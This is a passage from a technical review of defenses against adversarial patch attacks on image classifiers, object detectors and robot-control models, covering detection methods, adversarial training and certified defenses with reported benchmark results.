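Z-Mask trains only eight numbers, which set the thresholds for combining the maps. On COCO photographs, 200×200-pixel patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mean AP from 35.7 to 16.4, and Z-Mask raised it to 30.0. With a random pattern of the same size and no defense, the score was 30.8, so most of the remaining loss probably came from covering part of the scene. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, Z-Mask raised BiseNet's mean IoU under attack from 22.0% to 62.1%, compared with 68.7% on clean images.

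To test Z-Mask on printed patches, Rossolini and colleagues compared photographs from APRICOT with 1,000 clean COCO images. With Faster R-CNN, a random patched image had a higher Z-Mask score than a random clean one 98.6% of the time. Differences in scenes or cameras between the two datasets may have made the patched images easier to distinguish. A stricter test would use photographs of the same scenes with and without the patch.

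*Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2022) also bases a defense for object detectors on the patch's features. *Saliuitl* converts a feature map into black-and-white maps at many thresholds and looks for signs of an attack across them before trying to recover the clean prediction.

### Limiting a detector's use of distant context

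A patch can hide an object without touching it because detectors also use the surrounding scene. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a 100×100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416×416 images and optimized it to hide one class of object elsewhere in the image. They then tried to make YOLOv2 rely less on context.

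The main method, Grad-Defense, adds a term to the training loss. For each detection, it uses gradients to compute how strongly the detection's score depends on the features at each position, then scales these values to add up to 1. Minimizing the added term trains the network to keep as much of this total as possible inside the object's box. The term is −0.7 if 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, and −1 if all of it does.

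Saha and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One pasted objects into unrelated training scenes, and the other replaced the filters in later layers with 1×1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. The team optimized new patches against each version of the detector.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Mean AP, clean | Mean AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 |
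| Trained with pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| 1×1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 |

The 1×1 filters made the detector almost immune to the distant patch, but losing context reduced its accuracy nearly as much as the attack reduced the ordinary detector's. Grad-Defense recovered about 42% of the lost mean AP and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. None of these results covers a patch on the object itself, because such a patch influences the detector from inside the bounding box.

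### Limiting attention in transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into small squares and represents each one as a vector called a token. Its attention layers update a token by taking a weighted sum of information from all the others. The weight of token j is

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ is a score for how relevant it seems. With 196 tokens and equal scores, each receives a weight of 0.5%. If a patch raises one token's score by 6, that token receives 67%. It can then dominate the sum much as a large activation dominates an average.

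*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that attention can ignore naturally corrupted squares but that adversarial ones easily mislead it, and proposed smoothing the attention. A simple way to do this is to halve all the scores, which would reduce the weight in the example from 67% to 9%. *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) proposed making the aggregation robust. A designer could also cap the weight any one token receives. All these changes can weaken attention to useful tokens too, so clean accuracy needs checking afterwards.

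### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot. A wrong movement caused by a patch changes the next camera images, so errors can accumulate. Two defenses from 2026 use the model's internal responses without retraining it.

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, look for a single feature that signals a patch. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an internal representation as a combination of a few learned features. The defense works as follows:

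1. Train the autoencoder on representations from clean runs.
2. Switch a patch on and off during other runs and choose the feature whose strength most consistently follows the patch's presence.
3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the patch from the model's internal state.
4. When the probe raises an alarm, subtract part of the chosen feature from every token.

The subtraction is h' = h − g·λ·z·d, where h is the token's representation, z is the feature's strength, d is its direction and λ sets how much to remove. The switch g is 1 during an alarm and 0 otherwise.

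Horiba and colleagues tested the control model π0.5 on ten simulated household tasks, with 500 runs per condition. In one test, the patch was an ordinary picture of a robot gripper, not optimized against the model. It appeared three times per run, for ten frames each. Success was 54.4% without an attack, 30.4% with the patch alone, and 46.4% with the patch and the defense. When the patch appeared ten times per run, the defense raised success from 4.4% to 33.6%. Suppressing the feature all the time, without the detector, reduced success to 0% in both tests.

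The gains were smaller against an optimized patch, from 46.8% to 49.2% with three appearances and from 26.0% to 32.4% with ten. On SmolVLA, a second control model, the gains were at most 1.4 points, and the defense lowered clean success from 41.4% to 36.6%.

The detector's performance also depends on which patch it was trained on. The probe trained on the gripper picture caught only 16% to 23% of frames with white, black or noise patches and raised false alarms on 9.45% of clean frames.

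### Suppressing features that are also useful

The 0% result shows that a feature can be a good sign of a patch and still be unsafe to suppress in every frame. With three appearances, the patch was visible in only 30 frames of each run, so constant suppression mostly changed frames without a patch. The model may use the same feature to track its own gripper, which would explain why a picture of a gripper activates it. The 0% result could also have come from subtracting too much of the feature, which can push the representation into an unfamiliar state. Repeating the test with unrelated features at the same strength would help separate the two explanations.

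Constantly suppressing the feature chosen for the optimized patch was less destructive but still lowered π0.5's clean success from 54.4% to 35.2%. This damage also limits the benefit of better detection. When the optimized patch stayed in view throughout, success was 12.4% without the defense, 9.0% with it, and 7.4% with perfect detection. A printed patch on a table would often stay in view.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, avoid removing internal features. They use the control model's attention to decide which part of the camera image to edit:

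1. Find regions that keep attracting attention, and discount those that the known position of the arm and gripper explains.
2. Try up to nine edits on each region, including gray fill, blur and inpainting, and run the model on each result.
3. Keep edits that draw attention away from the region, provided that a different type of edit leaves attention elsewhere similar.
4. Choose the edit with the best combination of reduced attention and lower uncertainty about the next movement.
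5. Reuse it for up to 20 control steps while it remains valid, then compare it with new candidates.

The score in step 4 is mainly the relative drop in attention. If a region received 30% of the attention before the edit and 6% afterwards, the drop is 0.8. Lower uncertainty can add at most 0.3 to the score.

In 240 simulated runs with optimized patches, RECLAIM raised the success rate of the control model OpenVLA from 0% to 52.9%, while PAD raised it to 40.8%. The success rate without an attack or defense was 68.75%. Against three other attacks, the success rate with RECLAIM was between 38.3% and 54.6%. RECLAIM took 0.55 seconds per control step on average, about twice as long as the undefended model, but a step that compared all the edits took 5.9 seconds.

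Attention is ambiguous in the same way as the gripper feature, since the model also attends to objects it needs. When Zhu and colleagues filled every suspicious region with gray instead of testing the edits first, success was only 7.1%. The full method lowered success on long tasks without an attack from 50% to 30%. It helped a second model, NORA, much less, raising success under attack from 37.1% to 40.1%. The patches were generated in advance rather than optimized against RECLAIM, so these results do not cover an attacker who tries to keep attention on the patch low or make the edits misleading.

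### Do weaker activations make a weaker patch?

Rossolini and colleagues argue that a patch causing strong activations risks being detected or clipped, while one causing weak activations has too little influence to change the output. If they are right, knowing the defense helps an attacker only a little.

To study the relationship, they optimized patches with the combined loss

L = (1 − β)·L_activation + β·L_attack

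where lower values of L_activation mean weaker activations and lower values of L_attack mean more damage. As β fell, the patches produced weaker activations and did less damage. Their own adaptive attacks on Z-Mask also found no patch that escaped detection and remained effective.

The first experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because lowering β also reduces the weight on damage in the optimizer's objective. A more direct test would fix a limit on activations, just below the level that triggers the defense, and search for the most damaging patch under that limit. Repeating this at several limits would show how much damage each one still allows. The search would need many starting points and several patch sizes, and should include patches made for a single image and patterns that spread their influence over many positions. The calculation by Yu and colleagues does not cover those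 cases, because it assumes a universal patch with concentrated influence.

The test should also include meaningful pictures. The gripper picture did more damage to π0.5 than the optimized patch, and an image that resembles something the model expects may not need abnormal activations. The test should include clean images too, because a limit low enough to stop every patch is of little use if ordinary objects often exceed it. Even a long search could miss a harmful patch, so ruling one out requires a proof. Xiang and colleagues obtained one in PatchGuard by combining small receptive fields with clipping and masking of the features.

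## Training the classifier or detector on patched images

A defender can also change the model's weights so that the model gives the right answer with a patch in view. This adds no computation when the system runs, unlike a separate patch-finding network. The usual method is adversarial training, in which an attack keeps producing patches against the current weights while the model learns the correct answers for the patched images.

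### The min-max problem

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, wrote the goal for a classifier as

min over w of { E[ max over m, δ of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; w), y) ] + E[ L(f(x; w), y) ] }

Here f is the classifier, w its weights, y the correct label of image x, and L the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. As before, m marks the patch's position and δ holds its colours. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the most harmful patch for the current weights. The outer minimum is the defender's task of finding weights that keep the loss low even with that patch. The second term preserves accuracy on clean images.

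Training can only approximate the inner maximum. One round runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and keep half of them clean.
2. Choose a location for a patch in each of the others.
3. Freeze the weights and adjust the patch's pixels to raise the loss, usually for 5 to 50 steps.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the whole batch.

With 25 steps of patch optimization, a patched image needs 26 passes through the network per round instead of one.

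Searching for the worst location takes far more computation. A gradient shows how to change a pixel's colour but not where to move the patch, so the attack has to try positions one at a time. On a 224×224 image, a 70-pixel square that moves 5 pixels at a time has 961 possible positions. Optimizing a patch for 50 steps at each position would take about 48,000 passes for one image in one round.

### Early work on classifiers

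The rectangular occlusion attack in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find the position with the highest loss, then optimizes the colours only there. A faster version computes the loss gradient for the clean image once and tries the grey rectangle only where the gradients are largest, at 30 positions for faces and 10 for traffic signs.

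Simulated stickers on 40 images of stop signs lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100% to 25%. Adversarial training on faint perturbations raised accuracy on these images to 42.5%. Occlusion training raised it to 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the faster one, although the classifier had trained on a single square and the attack used several small rectangles.

Rao and colleagues instead let the patch move while the attack optimizes it. After each step, the attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the most harmful move. This takes five forward passes per step instead of one, while trying a single random direction takes two. The researchers trained on 8×8 patches in 32×32 images from CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and from a German traffic-sign dataset. The table shows robust accuracy against a test attack that searched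 all four directions.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Random colours, random position | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Optimized colours, fixed position | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimized colours, random position | 36.7% | 83.6% |
| Optimized colours, one direction tried per step | 37.2% | 89.6% |
| Optimized colours, four directions tried per step | 54.9% | 89.4% |

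The location search did not always beat random positions when both used the same amount of computation. With 50 forward passes per image, random positions gave 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and the four-way search gave 43.5%. The 64.3% also exceeds the best result in the table, which took 125 passes. On traffic signs, trying one direction remained best, at 89.6% compared with 80.0% for random positions.

These methods make a new patch for every image. A universal patch, which has to work on many images, takes much longer to optimize, and it goes out of date as the weights change. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, therefore kept a library of 1,000 patches and updated it throughout training. For each image, their method draws five patches from the library, takes the most harmful and optimizes it for five more steps. The model trains on the result,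 and the stored patch Ξ then moves part of the way towards the optimized patch ξ:

Ξ ← (1 − σ)·Ξ + σ·ξ

If σ is 0.25, a stored pixel of 0.4 whose optimized value is 0.8 becomes 0.5. Each stored patch has its own target label and step size, which keeps the library varied.

On 64×64 photographs with patches covering 14% of the area, the strongest of four attacks lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 55% to 2%. The classifier trained on patched images reached 59% on clean images and 53% under the strongest attack. Its training took about two days on one GPU, only an hour longer than standard adversarial training, while ordinary training took 11 hours. Metzen and colleagues also trained a traffic-light detector based on YOLOv3. A patch covering 0.45% of the image lowered mean AP from 41 to 9 for the ordinary detector and from 41 to 38 for the best detector trained on patched images.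 All three groups tested only digital patches.

### From classifiers to detectors

A photograph may contain many objects, and each could carry a patch. According to *PBCAT*, the occlusion method would need n·(t + k) passes per training step, where n is the number of objects, t the number of candidate positions and k the number of optimization steps. With ten objects, 30 positions and 50 optimization steps, it would need 800 passes.

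A detector's loss also combines several errors, such as wrong labels and misplaced boxes. A patch that raises the total loss may mainly shift the boxes, and training on it would prepare the detector poorly for an attack that hides people from it. If the patch always sits at the same point in an object's box, the detector may learn to infer the box from the patch's position.

PBCAT avoids the search by using gradients that training has to compute anyway:

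1. Give each object a 50% chance of carrying a square patch. The side is 0.28 times the diagonal of the object's box, and the position is random but usually near the centre.
2. Run the detector and compute the gradients for the pixels and the weights in one backward pass. Update the weights.
3. Move the patch's pixels 8 colour steps out of 255 in the direction that raises the loss, up to a total change of 64 steps. Also change every pixel in the image by up to 4 steps.
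4. Divide each patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 with the largest average gradients.
5. Repeat with the new perturbations, using each batch eight times in all.

The faint changes expose the detector to perturbations over the whole object, like those on adversarial clothing. Large patches with unrestricted colours can destroy the information the detector needs. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width reduced AP from 78.3 to 63.4 against ordinary patches and from 50.8 to 24.6 against one type of clothing.

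The next table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people under attacks optimized against each version of the detector. AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT limits the pattern to camouflage. The detector trained only on faint image changes comes from earlier work.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
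| Whole square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Gradient-chosen squares and faint changes | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on whole patches alone did not help, even against patches. Training on both whole patches and faint changes helped against AdvPatch but scored lower on clothing than training on faint changes alone. The large gain on clothing came from choosing squares by gradient. When the team kept a random half of the squares instead, AP against AdvTexture was only 14.2. The main comparison in *PBCAT* gives 60.2 for the full method against AdvTexture instead of 63.3, but this difference is too small to affect these conclusions.

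In the same comparison, none of the ten defenses without adversarial training scored above 6.0 against either kind of clothing. Jedi scored highest of the ten against AdvPatch, at 64.4.

However, PBCAT is sensitive to its settings. Keeping 70% of the squares instead of 50% lowered AP against AdvTexture to 19.0. Results also varied between detectors. On FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage, AP rose from 53.9 to 58.0 against AdvPatch and from 0.0 to 55.1 against AdvTexture. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP rose from 2.4 to 56.3 against AdvPatch and from 0.3 to 16.8 against AdvTexture. The method will probably need retuning for other detectors.

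### Combining adversarial training with spectral decomposition

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* adds a filter in front of a detector that has already trained on faint changes. The filter, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), uses a wavelet transform, which measures contrast at several scales while keeping track of where it occurs:

1. Convert the image to grey and divide it into blocks of 2×2 pixels.
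2. For each block, compute the differences between its columns, its rows and its diagonals, and combine them into one strength.
3. Shrink each block to one value and repeat on the smaller image to measure coarser patterns.
4. Smooth the strengths and mark places above a threshold, which is 0.17 at the finest scale and doubles at each coarser one.
5. Blur the marked places in the original image.
6. Run the detector on four versions of the image, filtered with zero to three scales, and merge the boxes.

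A block with columns of 0.9 and 0.1 has a strength of 0.8, well above the threshold, while a block with columns of 0.55 and 0.45 has a strength of only 0.1. The sixth step protects small or distant people, whose outlines the coarser scales might blur away.

An attacker who knows the threshold can keep every patch pixel between 0.415 and 0.585, so that the patch's wavelet strength never exceeds the threshold at any scale and the filter doesn't remove it. This attack lowered AP to 58.8 when ASD protected an ordinary detector, but only to 92.7 when the detector behind the filter was adversarially trained. The adversarially trained detector's lowest AP across three kinds of adaptive attack was 88.0, against patches optimized to fool the detector while keeping their wavelet strengths low.

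The paper's explanation is that patches too faint for the filter resemble the changes the detector was trained on, but they do so only roughly. The detector was trained on changes of at most 8 colour steps, while the low-contrast patch can vary by about 22 steps around mid-grey and may differ much more from the clothes it covers. The evidence for combining the filter and the detector therefore comes from tests against the attacks tried so far.

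The table shows how well Faster R-CNN detects people under adaptive attack, measured in AP. AdvTshirt, a patch for the front of a T-shirt, is larger than AdvPatch. The PBCAT figures come from the PBCAT paper's own tests, but the two papers' results for the detector trained on faint changes differ by less than 1.5 points, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

| Defense | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
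|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ASD alone | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Training on faint changes | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| ASD and training on faint changes | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | Not tested | 60.2 | 56.4 |

ASD with adversarial training did better than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and about as well against camouflage. Other filters also benefit from an adversarially trained detector. NAPGuard's AP against AdvPatch rose from 47.0 with an ordinary detector to 82.1 with the adversarially trained one, though the combination did not help against clothing.

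Attacks made without knowledge of the defense were much weaker. Against such AdvPatch patches, ASD scored 83.8 on its own and 93.2 with adversarial training. The physical test used 192 video frames for each type of adversarial clothing, and all the clothing was made to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. ASD alone scored 85.9 against AdvTexture but 19.0 against camouflage, whose limited colours produce less contrast. Without ASD, the adversarially trained detector already scored 99.0 against AdvTexture and 100 against camouflage, which left almost no room for ASD to improve the score. With ASD, it scored 100 against both. A stricter test would use printed clothes optimized against the combined system, since the jointly optimized clothes of Zhang and colleagues often beat a detector trained on faint changes.

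### Training a border instead of the weights

In *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a patterned border and left the detector's weights fixed. The system adds the same 80-pixel-wide border around every image before detection. Training optimizes a patch to hide people and the border to bring the detector's output back to what it was for the clean image.

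On Faster R-CNN, the border raised AP against the patch of Thys and colleagues from 49.2 to 69.3, or to 59.4 when the attacker optimized the patch with the border in place. Clean AP hardly changed. In the *PBCAT* retest, the border instead lowered AP under adaptive attack from 37.3 to 19.3, and clean AP from 96.2 to 69.1. The large drop in clean AP suggests that the border did not suit the detector in the retest, so a border may need new training for each detector. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the method is a poor choice for systems that must withstand informed attackers.

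### Patch sizes and attacks outside the training set

Wu and colleagues trained a face classifier on 70×70 squares, which cover about 10% of the image, and tested it on universal patches of several sizes. Accuracy was 97.3% when the patch covered 10% of the image and 96.5% at 15%, but fell to 63.2% at 20% and 44.1% at 25%. When they trained on a 100×50 rectangle instead, accuracy was 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%. A defender should therefore train on the largest patch the threat model allows, test on even larger ones, and check that training on larger patches does not weaken the model, as it did with PBCAT.

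Protection has transferred better to other types of attack. Rao and colleagues found that training on patches made for single images also protected against universal ones. In a test with one target label, this training cut the error rate from 74.8% to 9.1%. PBCAT's detector scored 90.9 against patches from T-SEA and 86.3 against a naturalistic patch, compared with 31.7 and 54.4 for the ordinary detector. The attacker had made both kinds of patch against the ordinary detector, so patches adapted to PBCAT's detector would probably do more damage.

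### Clean accuracy and training cost

The effect on clean images depends partly on where the training patches go. Rao and colleagues' classifiers lost no clean accuracy, but their patches never touched the central 10×10 pixels, which a real attacker has no reason to avoid. They found that allowing patches there could greatly reduce accuracy by hiding the object. Wu and colleagues allowed rectangles anywhere. With the full search, their accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%, although their face classifier lost no clean accuracy.

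A defense that barely lowers a detector's clean accuracy on pictures of people can lower it more elsewhere. ASD with adversarial training barely changed clean AP for people, but mean AP on COCO's 80 classes fell from 37.4 to 34.9. Its filter also raised the running time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

PBCAT's training took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes alone. Both figures exclude the earlier adversarial training of the detector's main network on ImageNet, which takes a lot of compute. *PBCAT* left out the YOLO detectors because no adversarially trained main network was available for them. When the ASD team trained YOLOv8 on faint changes, they had to replace its main network with a ResNet-50, and clean AP for people was still only 66.3, about 30 points below Faster R-CNN.

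### Signs that the training attack was too weak

A model can learn to resist the patches its training attack finds but remain vulnerable to others. The simplest check is to run a longer attack. Rao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier with 25-step attacks at random positions. Its accuracy was 83.6% against 10-step attacks and 81.9% against 100-step attacks, but it fell to 62.1% at 500 steps and 42.8% at 1,000, so a 100-step test would have overstated its robustness.

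Changing the attack's starting point can reveal the same weakness. Metzen and colleagues tested an older method that trains a model against a single, slowly changing patch. The model's accuracy was 41% when the test attack started from random colours, as in training, but 9% when the attack started from a shrunken photograph. They also started attacks from patches saved earlier in training, since a model can become vulnerable again to patches that a fresh attack no longer finds.

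The defender should also test patches in different positions. A traffic-sign classifier trained on patches in one fixed place was 97.0% accurate against patches there but 14.4% accurate against patches elsewhere. If accuracy drops sharply under any of these changes, the defender should strengthen the training attack and retrain before relying on the result.

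## Certifying a classifier by limiting how much of the image each vote sees

Some defenses offer a certificate, or proof of robustness, because a stronger attack may always find a patch that earlier tests missed. The most direct method is to calculate how far a patch could move the network's outputs. This has so far worked only for small networks, and many certified classifiers instead count votes that are each based on a small part of the image.

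### Bounding the network's outputs

The first certified defense, from *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, carries a range of possible values for each feature through the network, a method called interval bound propagation. If the patch's position is known, each pixel inside it can have any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its actual value. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant c, and the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

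W(u + l)/2 − |W|(u − l)/2 + c and W(u + l)/2 + |W|(u − l)/2 + c

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a feature equals 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is a patch pixel and x₂ is a pixel outside the patch with value 0.5. The feature then lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The image passes for this position if the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

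The ranges grow too wide because the method ignores how features depend on each other. If two features both equal x₁, their difference is always 0, but the method allows any value from −1 to 1. Training therefore has to find weights that keep the ranges narrow, which makes the network less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best network certified 30.3% of images against 5×5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. The result carried over fairly well to other patch shapes of about 25 pixels, with certified accuracy ranging from 25.1% for rectangles to 30.7% for parallelograms.

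The method also needs a separate pass through the network for each patch position. An n×n patch has (m − n + 1)² possible positions in an m×m image, which is 784 for a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 and 37,249 for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. Training a small network on all positions took 46 GPU-hours and gave 22.0% certified accuracy, while training it on ten random positions per image took less than an hour and gave 18.6%. The faster training made it possible to train the larger network that reached 30.3%, but the paper still described the method as unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

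Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, replaced the separate passes with a single optimization problem. They divide the image into fixed groups of four pixels and let the attacker change up to k groups, each by a distance of at most ε. Representing the attacker's choice exactly requires a yes-or-no variable for every group, which makes the problem slow to solve. The group-lasso relaxation replaces these variables with one condition:

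Σ ‖x_g − x*_g‖ ≤ kε

Here x*_g holds the original pixels of group g, x_g holds the changed ones, and the sum runs over all groups. Any allowed attack meets this condition because it changes at most k groups by at most ε each, so a proof that covers every change meeting the condition covers all allowed attacks. The condition also admits some changes that the attacker could not make. Semidefinite programming, a type of optimization over matrices, then bounds the network's output.

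For networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units, tested on 5×5-pixel images of digits, the relaxation took less than 0.1 seconds, while the version with yes-or-no variables took between 6.6 and 115.8 seconds. In a test on 50 images, the relaxation raised the worst-case score by only 0.34% on average.

Nakagawa and colleagues also tested two networks on full-size 28×28 digits, a smaller one with two hidden layers of 20 units and a larger one with three of 100. When the smaller network was adversarially trained, the relaxation verified 91% of images, compared with at most 70% for older methods. When the larger network was trained normally, the relaxation verified 69%, while two older methods verified 84%. The comparison is approximate because the older methods guard against faint changes to the whole image.

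These results are still far from a certificate against printed patches. The tests used values of ε from 0.02 to 0.30, while turning four black pixels white is a change of 2. Each test also ruled out only one wrong label. The larger network has about 100,000 weights, compared with roughly 25 million in ResNet-50.

### Counting the votes a patch can reach

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, avoid analysing the network altogether. Their method, derandomized smoothing, works as follows:

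1. Keep one vertical band of the image, b pixels wide, and blank out everything else.
2. Run a network trained on such bands. It votes for every label whose score exceeds a threshold, so it can also abstain or vote for several labels.
3. Repeat this for a band starting at each column, wrapping around at the edge. An image 224 pixels wide gives 224 bands.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

Suppose a patch p pixels wide starts at column i. A band overlaps it if the band starts anywhere from column i − b + 1 to column i + p − 1, which makes p + b − 1 bands. In the worst case, the patch takes all these votes from the winner and gives them to the runner-up. Each vote that switches reduces the lead by two, so the label cannot change if

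n₁ − n₂ > 2(p + b − 1)

where n₁ and n₂ are the winner's and runner-up's votes.

With a 32-pixel patch and 25-pixel bands, the patch touches 32 + 25 − 1 = 56 bands, so the lead must exceed 112 votes. A vote of 170 to 40 passes because the worst outcome is 114 to 96, while 150 to 50 fails because it could become 94 to 106. The second image may still be safe, since the calculation assumes that all 56 votes went to the winner and that the patch can redirect every one.

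The calculation uses only the patch's width, so the certificate also covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. A horizontal strip 100 pixels wide and 5 high has about half the area of the 32-pixel square, but it is not covered because it touches 124 bands. With 25-pixel bands, no image can be certified against a patch 88 or more pixels wide, because the required lead would be at least 224, the total number of bands.

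Two 32-pixel patches in different columns can touch 112 bands, which also raises the required lead above 224. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) similarly criticizes smoothing because artifacts in medical images may be irregular or spread over several regions.

The same count can check images after deployment. The image that arrives differs from the clean version of the scene by at most one patch, so if its winner leads by more than 112 votes, the clean version must have the same winner. If a patch redirects five votes in the first example, the result is 165 to 45 and the image still passes. If it redirects 20, the result is 150 to 60, so the label is still right but the image is no longer certified. Zhou and colleagues proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking defenses can't certify an image once a patch has changed the underlying classifier's label.

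### Why bands work better than scattered pixels

An earlier smoothing method kept randomly scattered pixels instead of a band. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3×3 patch in an 8×8 image, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2×2 block. Neighbouring pixels also reveal more about an object than scattered ones. On CIFAR-10, the scattered-pixel method certified at most 13.3% of images against 5×5 patches, while the band method certified 57.6%.

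The earlier method had to estimate the vote from thousands of random samples because there are so many ways to choose scattered pixels. There are few enough bands to classify every one and count the votes exactly, which is why the method is called derandomized. The exact count raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven points compared with random sampling of bands.

Wider bands give more accurate votes, but a patch overlaps more bands. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50.9% with bands one pixel wide, 58.1% with four pixels and 45.1% with eleven. The best width did not seem to depend on the patch size, so a defender may be able to use one trained network for several limits on patch size.

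Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. A patch touches (p + b − 1)² of them. The blocks certified slightly fewer CIFAR-10 images than the bands did and required 1,024 votes per image instead of 32.

The certificate does not apply to faint changes across the whole image, because they alter every band. Under one such attack, the smoothed classifier was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary one.

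### Using the network's own features as votes

A network with small receptive fields can produce all its votes in a single pass. BagNet, a modified ResNet-50, replaces many 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which limits the receptive fields in one version to 17×17 pixels. The classifier computes label scores from each feature and averages them.

Xiang and colleagues give the number of features that a patch can reach in each direction as

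w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where r is the width of the receptive field, s is the stride, meaning the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning is the same as for bands, except that the fields start only every s pixels. With a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel field and a stride of 8, w is 48/8 = 6. The patch can therefore affect a window of at most 6×6 features, or 36 of BagNet's 676.

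Clipped BagNet, a defense from 2020, stops a few extreme scores from deciding the average by replacing each score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. An ordinary score of 60 becomes 0.96, and an extreme score of 200 becomes almost exactly 1. Each of the 36 affected features can then favour a wrong label by at most 2, for a total of 72. An image passes if the right label leads by more than 72 among the features that the patch cannot reach.

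### PatchGuard's robust masking

Clipped BagNet keeps the patch's votes and only limits their size. PatchGuard removes the strongest group of votes for each label:

1. Set negative scores to zero. They contribute little on clean images, but an attacker could use them to lower the right label's total.
2. For each label, find the 6×6 window with the highest total score.
3. Remove that window and add up the label's remaining scores.
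4. Return the label with the highest remaining total.

With this procedure, a patch cannot raise a wrong label's remaining total above t, the label's total outside the patch's window. Let e be the total that the patch creates inside that window. If the defense removes the patch's window, t remains. If it removes another window, that window's total e' must be at least e, so the remaining total, t + e − e', is at most t.

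The patch can still lower the right label's total by reducing its scores in one window to zero. The defense then removes another window, so the right label can lose the scores from two windows. Suppose the scores for "dog" add up to 900 on a clean image and no window holds more than 150. At least 600 remains under any attack, so the image is certified if no other label has a total above 500. The actual certificate repeats this comparison for every possible patch position, using the exact scores.

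PatchGuard removes a window for each label even when there is no patch. Xiang and colleagues tried removing it only when it held more than a set share of the label's total evidence. With a 60% threshold, certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image fell from 86.7% to 38.7% on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, while clean accuracy rose by only half a point. An attacker can keep a patch's share just below the threshold, so a defender should always remove the window.

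The size of the receptive field mattered less. Against the same patches, PatchGuard certified 82.8% of ImageNette images with 9-pixel fields, 86.7% with 17-pixel fields and 86.0% with 33-pixel fields. Overestimating the patch size also reduced certification only slightly. With a window large enough for 3% patches, PatchGuard certified 87.1% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% with a window of the right size.

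### BagCert's tighter count

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) presents BagCert, which also uses small receptive fields. Each feature gives a yes-or-no vote on every label, so no vote can be extreme. Training computes gradients using a smooth curve in place of the yes-or-no cutoff, the same kind of substitute that PatchZero's adaptive attack uses. This lets BagCert train directly for high certified accuracy, whereas the earlier methods add their vote limits to a network afterwards and have to tune them separately.

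BagCert also uses the positions of the votes. An image passes if, for every patch position and every other label,

D > |R|

where R is the set of votes that the patch can reach and D is the winner's lead among all the others. The patch can at worst turn every vote in R against the winner, so it can shift the result by no more than |R| from D.

This rule can certify the image that failed the band test with 150 votes to 50. If the votes for both labels are spread evenly across the image, any 56 neighbouring bands contain about a quarter of the winner's lead, or 25 votes. The other bands give the winner a lead of 75, which is more than the 56 votes those bands could give the other label. The simpler rule fails because it counts all 56 bands as votes for the winner.

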